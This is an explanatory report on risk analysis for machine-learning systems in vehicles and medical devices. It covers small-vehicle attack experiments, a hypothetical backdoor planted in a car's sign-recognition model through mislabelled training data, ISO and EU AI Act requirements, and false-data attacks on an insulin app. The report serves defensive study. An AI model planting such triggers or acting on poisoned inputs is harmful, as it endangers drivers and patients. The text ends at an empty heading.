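*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) reports tests on small research vehicles that follow a track at one to two metres per second. A neural network picks a target point on the road from a single camera's image, and a controller steers towards it. The tests covered five classes of attack: a quick alteration of the image, a slower repeated alteration, interception of data inside the vehicle, denial of service, and false lane lines from a projector. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

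| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.018 | – | – |
| Quick image alteration | 0.272 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| Repeated image alteration | 0.419 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
| Interception: noise added to images | 0.196 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Interception: images replaced | 0.342 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Interception: steering command replaced | 0.723 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
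| Denial of service: delay | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Denial of service: dropped frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Projected lane lines | 0.274 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Repeatedly altering the images slowed the vehicle's processor so much because the attack ran on it. An attacker who prepared the images elsewhere might cause the steering error without the delay. Replacing the steering command had the largest average effect on steering, but the effect varied so widely between runs that it was the only steering result in the table that was not statistically significant.

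Steering measurements can understate the danger of denial of service, which seems almost harmless by that measure alone. Nguyen and colleagues measured deviation from the average steering value in normal driving, so a vehicle that kept its wheels nearly straight through a bend, because its last image was out of date, could have a low deviation as it left the track. The danger also depends on speed, because a faster vehicle travels farther between images. The camera normally delivers 30 frames a second, and a 74.8% drop leaves about 7.6. At two metres per second, the vehicle then travels 26 centimetres between frames instead of 7. A car at 15 metres per second would travel two metres instead of half a metre.

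Nguyen and colleagues showed that the attacks change commands and timing on real hardware, but not that these changes affect safety. They say they did not measure lane departures or collisions and tested no defences.

### The break-in that the experiment takes for granted

The small-vehicle study assumes that the attacker has already broken in, knows the neural network completely and can change data inside the vehicle. It does not identify a particular threat or vulnerability at the start of the chain, or estimate how often a break-in would succeed. As at an AND gate in the drone's tree, the analyst has to multiply the probability of access by the probability of a physical effect once the attacker is in. The experiment can help estimate only the second probability. For example, if an attacker gets in on one attempt in 1,000 and then forces the vehicle off course half the time, the overall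 probability is one in 2,000 per attempt. If better login protection made break-ins ten times rarer, it would fall to one in 20,000 with no change to the neural network.

The projector attack is an exception because it requires only a projector beside the track, not access to the vehicle's software. Its effect on steering (0.274) was almost the same as that of the quick image alteration (0.272). An analyst who compared only the consequences would therefore rate the two attacks alike, although projecting lines requires far less access. Replacing the steering command belongs in the chain as a conventional attack, because it bypasses the neural network and a more robust network would not stop it.

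### What each kind of test can establish

An open-loop test can show that an attack changes an output, and it is practical to run for thousands of attacks. But an attack that usually fails in such a test may still be dangerous. Attacks on Alpamayo 1's trajectory worked in only a third of recorded situations but in 72% of simulated drives.

Tests on small vehicles can show whether an attack works within the time limits of real hardware and how much delay it causes. They provide little evidence of how severe the consequences would be on a public road, where cars are faster and heavier and usually have more sensors. Open-loop tests can count collisions, but only between a short planned path and recorded traffic. Among these studies, only the closed-loop simulations recorded collisions that developed as a car under attack kept driving. Their results depend on how realistic the simulated attack,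 traffic and timing are, and on having enough runs to separate the attack's effects from chance.

For the denial-of-service attack, a useful next step would be to set the simulator to the 7.6 frames a second measured on the small vehicle, stop it from waiting for late answers, and run the same routes many times with and without the attack. Counts of collisions, lane departures and needless stops would fill the safety column, but the probability of a break-in would still have to come from another source.

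## A poisoned update to a car's camera model: the chain in standards and EU law

The tests on small vehicles assumed that the attacker already had access. A carmaker also has to work out how an attacker could gain it. The industry does this with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. A TARA covers all five links of the chain, but in a different order and under other names.

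### Two ways to corrupt the update

This case and all its ratings are hypothetical. A car stops by itself at STOP signs while its driver supervises. Twice a year, the carmaker retrains the camera model that recognises the signs, using new road images that an outside firm has labelled. It compresses the model to fit the car's computer and sends it over the air to 200,000 cars.

An attacker wants cars to drive through a particular junction without stopping, and has two possible paths:

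- On the labelling path, an employee of the outside firm labels pictures of STOP signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. The trained model recognises ordinary signs correctly but mistakes a STOP sign with the sticker for a speed limit.
- On the delivery path, an intruder replaces the model file before it reaches the cars.

The sticker is a textbook example, which Berghoff and colleagues used in 2020 to explain why the usual tests rarely reveal a hidden trigger.

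### The seven steps of a TARA

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to TARA for system architects, lists the steps in the first column below.

| TARA step | Link in the chain | Entry for the poisoned update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify assets | Where a vulnerability may lie | Training images and labels, and the model file; both need integrity |
| 2. Describe threat scenarios | Attack and security effect | The model loses its integrity, and cars misread STOP signs |
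| 3. Rate the impact | Consequence, including the safety effect | A car enters a junction without stopping and hits crossing traffic: severe |
| 4. Analyse attack paths | Threat, vulnerability and attack | Labelling path and delivery path |
| 5. Rate feasibility | Attack | Medium for labelling, low for delivery |
| 6. Determine the risk value | Criticality | 4 out of 5 |
| 7. Decide on treatment | Countermeasure | Reduce the risk |

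In the third step, analysts rate the damage separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy, on four levels from negligible to severe. For the poisoned update, the safety damage is severe because people could die. The financial and operational damage is major because the carmaker would have to withdraw the update and switch off the function. The privacy damage is negligible. The ship table had a single severity rating for all kinds of damage.

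The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility. One of its example approaches adds up points for five factors that make an attack harder. In this hypothetical, each factor gets 0 to 4 points. A total of 0 to 5 means high feasibility, 6 to 10 medium, 11 to 15 low, and more than 15 very low.

| Factor | Labelling path | Delivery path |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 2 |
| Specialist expertise | 2 | 4 |
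| Knowledge of the component | 1 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 3 |
| Equipment | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 13 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low |

The employee handles the images every day and needs little knowledge of the car, but has to wait for the next retraining. The intruder needs more skill and has to get past the carmaker's defences.

When several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example is to use the highest feasibility among them, which here is medium. In this carmaker's matrix, the risk value for a severe impact is 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high, and the value for a major impact is one lower. The poisoned update has a severe impact and medium feasibility, so its risk value is 4.

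None of the five factors covers motive, so an analyst who wants the full chain has to add who would carry out the attack and why. Feasibility measures how hard an attack is, not how often anyone will try it, so it can't replace the probabilities in the warehouse calculation.

### A signature on a poisoned file

In the last step, the carmaker can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) recommends checksums or digital signatures for pre-trained models from outside suppliers. A signature on the update is an obvious measure against the intruder, because it shows that the car has received the file the carmaker released. On the labelling path, however, the carmaker trains the poisoned model itself and will sign it, so the signature does not stop the attack.

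| Countermeasures | Labelling path | Delivery path | Impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | Severe | 4 |
| Signature | Medium | Very low | Severe | 4 |
| Audit of the labels | Low | Low | Severe | 3 |
| Signature and audit | Low | Very low | Severe | 3 |
| Signature, audit and emergency braking by radar | Low | Very low | Major | 2 |

The signature alone leaves the risk value at 4 because the value depends only on the easiest attack path. The audit lowers it to 3 with or without the signature, so a manager who looked only at the last column might drop the signature. The delivery path would then be as easy as the labelling path, and the attacker could try both.

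The value of the audit depends on which images the auditors check. Suppose that 200 of a million images have a false label. If auditors check n images at random and recognise every false label they see, the probability of finding at least one is:

P(find) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of images with a false label. For 1,000 images from the whole set, f is 0.0002 and the probability is 18%. If the auditors instead pick 1,000 of the 40,000 images labelled as speed limits, f is 0.005 and the probability is 99%. They don't know which signs an attacker has chosen, so they would need a separate sample for each type of sign. This audit would also miss poisoning attacks that leave the labels correct.

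Two common precautions against bad updates are less effective against this attack. Sending the update to a few cars first reveals ordinary errors, but a hidden trigger causes no errors until somebody puts up the sticker. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training module from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, suggests reverting to a safe model if the current one behaves strangely. Reverting works only if the older model was not trained on the same employee's labels.

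Smith and Ingram cite research in which side effects of compressing a model act as the trigger. The full-size model may then pass every test, so the carmaker has to test the compressed version that the cars will run.

Radar braking reduces the impact because it doesn't use the camera model and can slow the car before a collision. The carmaker might then retain the remaining risk if it assumes that the labelling firm screens its staff. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the carmaker would record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor.

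### Where the safety engineers take over

The TARA rates the safety effect only as "severe", which is too coarse for engineers who have to design the car's response. They use a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262, the standard for dangers caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A HARA rates the severity of the injuries, the exposure (how common the dangerous driving situation is) and the controllability (whether the driver or others can still prevent the harm). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

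The missed STOP sign has severity S3, the highest level, because a collision with crossing traffic can kill. Exposure is E4, also the highest, if the car comes to such junctions on almost every drive. A supervising driver can often brake in time, which suggests controllability C2 and gives ASIL C. Without a supervising driver, controllability would be C3 and the result would be ASIL D.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines a HARA and a TARA for camera systems in highly automated cars. Pavlitska and her colleagues rated manipulated inputs C3, the least controllable class, because the most automated of these cars cannot fall back on a driver.

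In a security case, exposure still refers to the driving situation, so a team must not lower it because attacks are rare. Exposure ratings are also based on the assumption that failures and situations coincide by chance, but an attacker can choose to place a sticker at the busiest junction.

The poisoned model doesn't fit ISO 26262 well, because nothing in the car is broken and the computer runs the file as it arrived. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a correctly built model fails to recognise a snow-covered sign. Honest labelling mistakes could produce the same behaviour as the attack, and Berghoff and colleagues reported in 2020 that up to 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise traces unintended outputs to both hostile and innocent changes in the model, its inputs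 or its training data. The engineers who apply ISO 21448 and the analysts who carry out the TARA may therefore be investigating the same error. The remedy depends on the cause, because better instructions would help labellers avoid mistakes but wouldn't prevent deliberate mislabelling.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, deals with the model itself. Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and laws and found its guidance on machine-learning risks the most comprehensive, but they concluded that the nine documents still don't fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. The specification's recommendations include redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. In the hypothetical, the carmaker would apply it when setting requirements for the labels and for tests of the compressed model.

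### What two teams can lose between them

The threats covered by their own analysis depend on where they drew the system boundary. They identified six assets but excluded three that the weaknesses of neural networks do not directly affect, including the model update and training pipeline. Their table still lists poisoned training data as an attack on the network's behaviour, with high feasibility, high risk and dataset monitoring as the treatment, but it has no row for a replaced model file. That omission is reasonable in a study of neural networks, but a carmaker that copied the table would miss the delivery path.

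In this hypothetical case, the security team might analyse the update server and the car's receiver, while the safety team analyses everything from the camera to the brakes. Neither would then examine the labelling firm. The safety team might also count a map of known STOP signs as an independent safeguard, without knowing that the map arrives through the same update channel as the model.

Information is also lost when analyses use different rating scales. Pavlitska and colleagues rated poisoning as highly feasible because they considered it easy to inject images, while the rating in the hypothetical example is medium. On the carmaker's matrix, high feasibility would raise the risk value from 4 to 5. Both ratings could be right, since anyone may be able to add pictures to a public collection, but an attack through the labelling process requires a job at the firm. Without the reasons behind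 the ratings, a second team cannot tell whether the two analyses disagree or describe different attackers.

The two kinds of analysis can treat the same problem very differently. In their TARA, Pavlitska and colleagues treated late delivery of the camera system's output to the planning software as an internal issue with low feasibility, and accepted the risk with monitoring. In their HARA, a late response means that the car fails to brake or steer in time and the driver cannot intervene, which is C3. These ratings don't contradict each other, because feasibility measures how easily an attack can be carried out, while C3 describes how little the driver can do to avoid harm. But a safety team that saw only the low feasibility rating would have little reason to prepare for a denial-of-service attack like the one on the small vehicles.

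Neither scale accounts for fleet size. An attack on one car can already reach the top levels, Severe and S3, so a poisoned update to 200,000 cars can't be rated any higher.

Converting risk values into ASILs would not solve these problems, because a risk value, unlike an ASIL, depends on how hard the attack is. The teams would do better to describe the dangerous event in the same words, record both ratings beside it, and list every supplier and update channel that either team has left out.

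### What Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many safety components of products. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, in the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
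- evaluate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, along with any that appear in data collected after the sale;
- reduce risks first through design, then through protective measures, and finally through information and training;
- test the system before sale against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance.

The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. A TARA organised by threat scenario would not be enough to show this, because several attacks can lead to one hazard. The provider would have to group the TARA's rows by safety effect.

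The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning), attacks on pre-trained components (model poisoning), manipulated inputs (adversarial examples), attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

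The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits the intruder better than the employee, who has permission to work on the labels. But the article also names data poisoning without limiting who carries it out, which removes most of the doubt about whether it covers the employee. It does not specify how many labels to audit or how often a trigger may work, and "where appropriate" leaves the provider to justify its choice.

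### Cars follow a different legal route

Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to an ordinary car. The Act divides product laws into two groups, and vehicle approval is in the group called Section B. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B, and these two articles are not among them.

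The high-risk requirements can still affect the car indirectly. *Article 107* requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on vehicle approval that concern AI safety components. *Article 109* contains a similar duty under the EU's vehicle safety regulation. A duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to apply them, and neither article sets a deadline for new vehicle rules.

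The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, changed the dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The duty to consider the high-risk requirements in new vehicle rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the separate uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products, but not Articles 9 and 15 for cars |

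Some summaries omit this exception. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, written for the transport sector, cites vehicle safety components as an example of products subject to obligations from August 2028. The amended Article 2 doesn't support this claim for the obligations in Articles 9 and 15.

The same amendments moved machinery into Section B, so machines such as the driverless warehouse vehicle now follow an indirect route too. For machinery, however, the Commission has a deadline. It must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

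The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether a camera that only displays speed limits counts may depend on how the driver or the car responds to a wrong sign. Tests that check only the dashboard display, like the one on four commercial cars, are therefore not enough to decide whether the camera is a safety component.

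### The missing cybersecurity standard

European standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

The planned AI cybersecurity standard has the draft number prEN 18282. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described the AI Act standards as still to come. The European Union gave their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. Until the standard is available, a provider has to use its own evidence to argue that its defences against poisoning are adequate.

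Under the amendments, high-risk systems also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and fulfil certain conditions in it.

### Should carmakers extend TARA or replace it?

Carmakers already have to carry out TARAs, and their suppliers know the format. Article 9 allows providers to combine its risk management with procedures required by other EU laws. Many defences against a poisoned update, such as access controls and signatures, are also conventional. Smith and Ingram think that an attacker with access will often find ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems more practical than mathematically designed inputs.

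*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) extends ISO/SAE 21434. It keeps the standard's first steps and links them to STRIDE, the checklist used for the ship's table, and to CAPEC, a catalogue of known attack patterns. The links make entries easier to trace, but analysts will find an attack on training data only if the catalogue includes that attack or their asset list includes the training data.

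Smith and Ingram also argue for AI-specific procedures. They say traditional assessments often overlook attacks on AI because attackers' aims have changed. An intruder who once wanted administrator rights may now want a model to give wrong answers or run slowly. They describe attacks through supply chains that a car's wiring diagram would not include. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and similar files exploiting the same weakness were still turning up a year later.

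*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related gap in existing tools that automate TARA. They use fixed lists of threats, which lack the detail that manufacturers need for individual functions. The paper's system, DefenseWeaver, uses language models to build attack trees from a description of the car's components, and it outperformed human experts in six scenarios. The AI here performs the TARA and is not the component being assessed. If the description covers only the car, the attack tree may still omit the labelling firm.

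Pavlitska and colleagues took a middle course, combining existing procedures and applying them to the weaknesses of neural networks. They noted that an earlier study of AI security risks in cars had not completed a full threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Their own ratings cover only cameras and are based on their judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

Extending TARA is the better choice for the poisoned update, because a separate AI procedure would create one more boundary where an attack path could be missed. The extended TARA needs, at least, to list the training data and everyone who can change it as assets, include tests for hidden triggers in the compressed model, and link each wrong output to a hazard in the HARA. The carmaker could test this by having a test team plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the training data. If the audit misses the trigger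 and the model passes its usual tests, the rating for the labelling path should go back to medium.

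## Medical devices with machine learning: working backwards from the harm

In a TARA, carmakers list their assets and follow attack paths to the damage, while the ship table began with the attackers. Either method can miss a path that starts outside the analyst's list. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts instead first agree on the harm they want to prevent, then work back to the commands that could cause it, and consider attackers only at the end.

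Working backwards from the harm suits medical devices because the possible harms are few, while the equipment used with the device varies from patient to patient. For example, d-Nav is an app that recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can kill the patient, whether the wrong number came from the glucose meter, the phone or the home Wi-Fi.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps. For an insulin app, they might look like this:

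1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people involved find unacceptable, such as a patient's death. One hazard here is blood glucose that is too low (hypoglycaemia), which could lead to that loss if the patient is asleep or driving.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The app controls the insulin dose through a pump or the patient, and the glucose meter provides feedback. Every controller has a process model, which is its information about the thing it controls. For the app, this includes an estimate of the patient's glucose.
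3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out the scenarios in which these unsafe control actions could occur, or in which a safe command might not take effect.

In the third step, analysts check each command for four types of error. The insulin examples are illustrations.

| Type of error | Example for an insulin app | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
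| The controller does not give a command that is needed | No dose when glucose is high and rising | Glucose too high |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in this context | More insulin than the patient needs | Glucose too low |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A mealtime dose long after the meal | Glucose too high, then too low |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after glucose has reached its target | Glucose too low |

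The context matters because a dose that is right before a large meal may be dangerous at bedtime.

In the fourth step, analysts look for causes throughout the control loop. The app may contain a programming error, a false reading may corrupt its process model, or a blocked pump may deliver less insulin than the app ordered. To cover security, they also ask whether an adversary could cause each of these problems. Young and Leveson presented this version of STPA, called STPA-Sec, in *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013).

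Most of the analysis is therefore the same for accidents and attacks. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, found that conventional hazard analyses start from chance events and leave out those caused by cyberattacks. Engineers also often discard scenarios that require several independent failures, although an attacker can cause several at once.

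STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas list an unsafe control action regardless of how likely it is, even if a safeguard should catch it. This keeps analysts from dismissing a danger too early, but they need another method to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

### A false reading and an insulin overdose

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA-Sec to d-Nav. In the setup it analyses, a glucose meter sends readings over Wi-Fi to a cloud server. A machine-learning model on the server predicts the patient's future glucose, and a calculator converts the prediction into an insulin dose. The dose goes to a pump, or the app displays it for the patient to inject.

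They chose hypoglycaemia as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe control action, then looked for a way an attacker could cause it. The result fits the five links, with the hazard and the harm added. An STPA-Sec analyst would fill in this table from the harm upwards. The countermeasures are examples.

| Link | Entry for d-Nav |
|---|---|
| Countermeasures | Readings with a digital signature; a limit on doses |
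| Threat | Someone who wants to harm a particular patient |
| Vulnerability | The patient's Wi-Fi router has a known flaw that nobody has patched |
| Attack | The attacker changes glucose readings on their way to the model |
| Security effect | The readings lose integrity, and the model makes a wrong prediction |
| Safety effect | The pump or the patient administers too much insulin |
| Hazard | The patient's glucose falls too low |
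| Harm | Injury or death |

SAM, a tool built around a language model, generated the attack as a sequence of nine steps. The first six describe what the attacker does to the network and the data, and the last three cover the wrong prediction, the excessive dose and its delivery.

Two of the steps are in the wrong order. The attacker replaces the readings in step five but doesn't calculate the false value until step six. In their text, Mitra and colleagues correctly put the calculation before the false data. The error doesn't affect the hazard, but it could mislead a manufacturer that wanted to detect the attack at a particular step.

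SAM also generates attack steps without considering existing safety margins, so the manufacturer has to remove any attacks that the device's safeguards already prevent. For example, if d-Nav limited the dose, the false reading could still corrupt the prediction without causing an overdose. Mitra and colleagues did not try the attack on a real device or a simulated patient, so the chain is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works from end to end.

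### What recalls and vulnerability records add

Mitra and colleagues used public records to identify both harms and possible ways to attack a device. For d-Nav, they used vulnerability databases to find potential weaknesses in a compatible glucose meter, two Wi-Fi connections, the connection between the cloud server and the model, and the phone's operating system.

Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supplied evidence about consequences. Software matched passages in these reports to parts of the control structure, so analysts could see which safety constraints had failed and count the causes across many incidents. The researchers had earlier used the same method to analyse more than 10,000 reports on surgical robots.

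Their findings on devices with machine learning include:

- Of 15 devices they examined by hand, 11 were open to false data, with possible consequences from loss of vision to death.
- Users and manufacturers reported more than 1,460 adverse events between 2015 and 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries.
- About 60.7% of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results.
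- For more than 65% of the authorised devices, the manufacturer's public summary described either no method of security assessment or an inadequate one.

The figure of 11 out of 15 is based on known weaknesses in equipment that the devices can connect to, not on successful attacks. The adverse events show that bad inputs already reach these devices without an attacker, which makes the middle of the chain more believable. They can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack, or even a failure rate, because the number of reports depends on who chooses to report and how many people use each device.

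Two recalls show a more direct route to an overdose. One concerned a possible security weakness in remote controls for insulin pumps and affected more than 90,000 users. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps because an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly and change how much insulin a pump delivered.

An attacker who can command the pump does not need to deceive a model. An analyst who starts with "excess insulin" should find this route, because STPA covers the path from the controller to the pump as well as the readings that come back, but one who starts with attacks on machine learning could easily miss it. Mitra and colleagues restrict their attack scenarios to false data reaching the model, so their d-Nav chain covers only one of the routes to the hazard they chose.

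### SAMD: generating the scenarios automatically

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated more of the process. Their tool, published in May, needs four inputs: the device's control structure, a description of what it does, its machine-learning technique with known weaknesses, and general information on how attackers inject false data. It then works in three stages:

1. Two language-processing programs find the technologies named in the device's documents, such as Bluetooth or Linux. SAMD discards any term that does not appear word for word in the documents.
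2. For each technology, SAMD retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries in a public vulnerability database. A language model, GPT-4o, then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each weakness could let an attacker insert or change data that reaches the medical model.
3. For each relevant vulnerability, a language model writes an attack scenario with five headings, from reconnaissance to the impact on the patient. Its instructions include the system description, the path of the data and a known type of attack on the medical model. They forbid exploit code.

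In one scenario, an attacker changes the exposure of retinal images analyzed by IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. The software then grades the disease incorrectly, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five devices that the FDA had cleared.

| Device | Function | Vulnerabilities flagged | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios judged correct |
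|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents, but manufacturers keep many others confidential. It retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and flagged 57 as relevant. The researchers confirmed 36 of those 57 (63.2%). To look for missed cases, they checked 22 of the 108 rejected entries and found no relevant ones. That is encouraging, but if 10 of the 108 had been relevant, a random sample of 22 would still have missed all of them about 9% of the time.

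The headline accuracy for the scenarios is 95.3%, the average of the five percentages in the table. This average gives KIDScore's single scenario as much weight as IDx-DR's 17 combined. If every scenario is weighted equally, the accuracy is 89% (32 of 36 correct).

The researchers also manually removed the 21 irrelevant vulnerabilities before generating these scenarios. Otherwise, SAMD would have generated 57 scenarios, of which only 32 (56%) would have been both relevant and correct.

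Two other language models, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the 36 scenarios. A scenario counted as correct only if both models accepted every step. The judges assessed whether the steps fitted the device and the vulnerability, but nobody carried out the attacks. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review.

They chose GPT-4o to write the scenarios after comparing it with GPT-4 and Llama 3 on one scenario per device. By their own manual check, 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps were correct, 94.4% of GPT-4's and 93.6% of Llama 3's. Five scenarios are too few to rank models whose results are this close. The ranking is also of little use now, because all three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are well behind current ones. SAMD can run with newer models.

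SAMD was also much faster than a person would be. It analysed IDx-DR in about three minutes, while the researchers estimate that analysis by hand would take 5.5 hours. Their formula for SAMD's running time gives almost nine minutes for the same device, and they do not explain the discrepancy. If a person spent two minutes checking each of the 22 flagged vulnerabilities, that would add 44 minutes.

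SAMD leaves the early steps of STPA-Sec to the manufacturer. The published instructions for the language model contain no hazard or unsafe control action, so the model works forwards from a known vulnerability to any harm it can link to that vulnerability. If a hazard has no matching entry in the database, SAMD generates no scenario for it. Because SAMD is limited to ten recent entries, it can also miss an older vulnerability in a router that a patient has never updated.

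### Leveson's objection to chains

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the theory behind STPA, thinks that chains of events are a poor way to explain many accidents. In 2004, Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, gave three reasons that matter here:

- A chain usually runs in one direction, which makes it hard to represent feedback.
- It tends to include the events just before an accident and leave out management decisions made years earlier.
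- It usually consists of failures and errors, although an accident can happen when every component works as specified.

She also argued that choosing events and the links between them is subjective. Before a passenger jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot entered "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson listed seven explanations for the link between the entry and the turn, including the crew's haste, a mismatch between the chart and the computer, inadequate training and the lack of an international standard. An investigator who picked only one could blame the pilot and leave the chart unchanged.

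A chain can still record a single path through a control model. Leveson and Thomas describe chains of failure events as a subset of their accident model. Thomas (2024) illustrates such a path with a spacecraft. The landing legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor reports a touchdown, the computer wrongly registers that the spacecraft is on the ground, and it shuts down the engines in mid-air. The handbook gives a similar account of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Every component met its requirements in that accident, but the sequence is still easy to write as a chain.

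### Testing the objection on the insulin app

An invented, much simplified variation on the d-Nav case shows how far this reply works. Suppose the cloud server repeats the last glucose reading whenever no new one arrives, and the model treats every reading as current. Both work as designed. The app recommends enough insulin to bring the reading down to 120 milligrams per decilitre, and each dose takes full effect before the next.

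An attacker blocks the meter's connection just after it has sent a correct reading of 150. The app keeps receiving 150, so it recommends a dose that lowers glucose by 30 each time:

- After the first dose, glucose is 150 − 30 = 120.
- After the second dose, it is 120 − 30 = 90.
- After the third dose, it is 90 − 30 = 60, which is too low.

If the feedback had worked, the app would have received a reading of 120 after the first dose and stopped recommending doses. The first dose was correct, and none of the three was unusually large. A limit on single doses would therefore not help, though an analyst who recorded the chain as "false reading, excessive dose, low glucose" might recommend one. A limit on the total dose over several hours would help, as would a rule that the app gives no advice when its latest reading is too old.

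Leveson's point about feedback therefore holds for a chain that goes round the loop only once. The analyst can repair the chain by recording that the dose repeats while the reading stays the same, but has to examine the control loop to discover this.

Her point about accidents in which no part fails is less of a problem. The vulnerability is the combination of a server that repeats old readings and a model that cannot recognise them. An analyst can enter this combination in the chain if "vulnerability" can mean more than a defect in one component. SAMD would probably miss it, because the tool searches for published flaws in individual technologies. It also instructs the language model to reject any flaw that only causes denial of service, although this attacker only needs to block the connection.

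The chain is weakest on management causes. Hallajiyan and colleagues point out that patients or healthcare providers often connect the parts of a medical system after the sale, without any expertise in security. "The server repeats old readings" does not explain why the manufacturer approved that server, or who should have tested it with the app. To find out, the analyst has to add the manufacturer to the control structure, above the app. Approving a server is then a control action, and complaints from patients are feedback. For example, complaints about old readings might never reach the manufacturer, which continues to recommend the server. This path also fits in a chain, but an analyst who had drawn only the meter, the model and the pump would have missed it.

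The objection is therefore stronger against using chains to search for dangers than against using them to record dangers. The manufacturer would do best to draw the control structure first, then write each dangerous path as a chain that names the unsafe control action it leads to. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

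A control structure also has limits when a controller has learned its behaviour. Mitra and colleagues identify the technique in the d-Nav case as reinforcement learning, the kind of trial-and-error training used for the surveillance drone's route planner. As with end-to-end driving systems, an analyst cannot directly read what such a model has estimated. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL-STPA* that standard STPA assumes analysts can isolate individual control actions, whereas a learned controller spreads its decisions across a neural network.

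Their adaptation divides the task into phases and tests the controller in each one under disturbances such as noisy sensors and delayed responses. They demonstrated it on a simulated delivery drone, with separate phases for navigation, avoiding obstacles and landing. For an insulin controller, the phases might be meals, exercise and sleep. Such tests can reveal unsafe behaviour, but Senczyszyn and colleagues say the tests can't guarantee safety for every learned controller.

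### A wargame to find what the defenders missed

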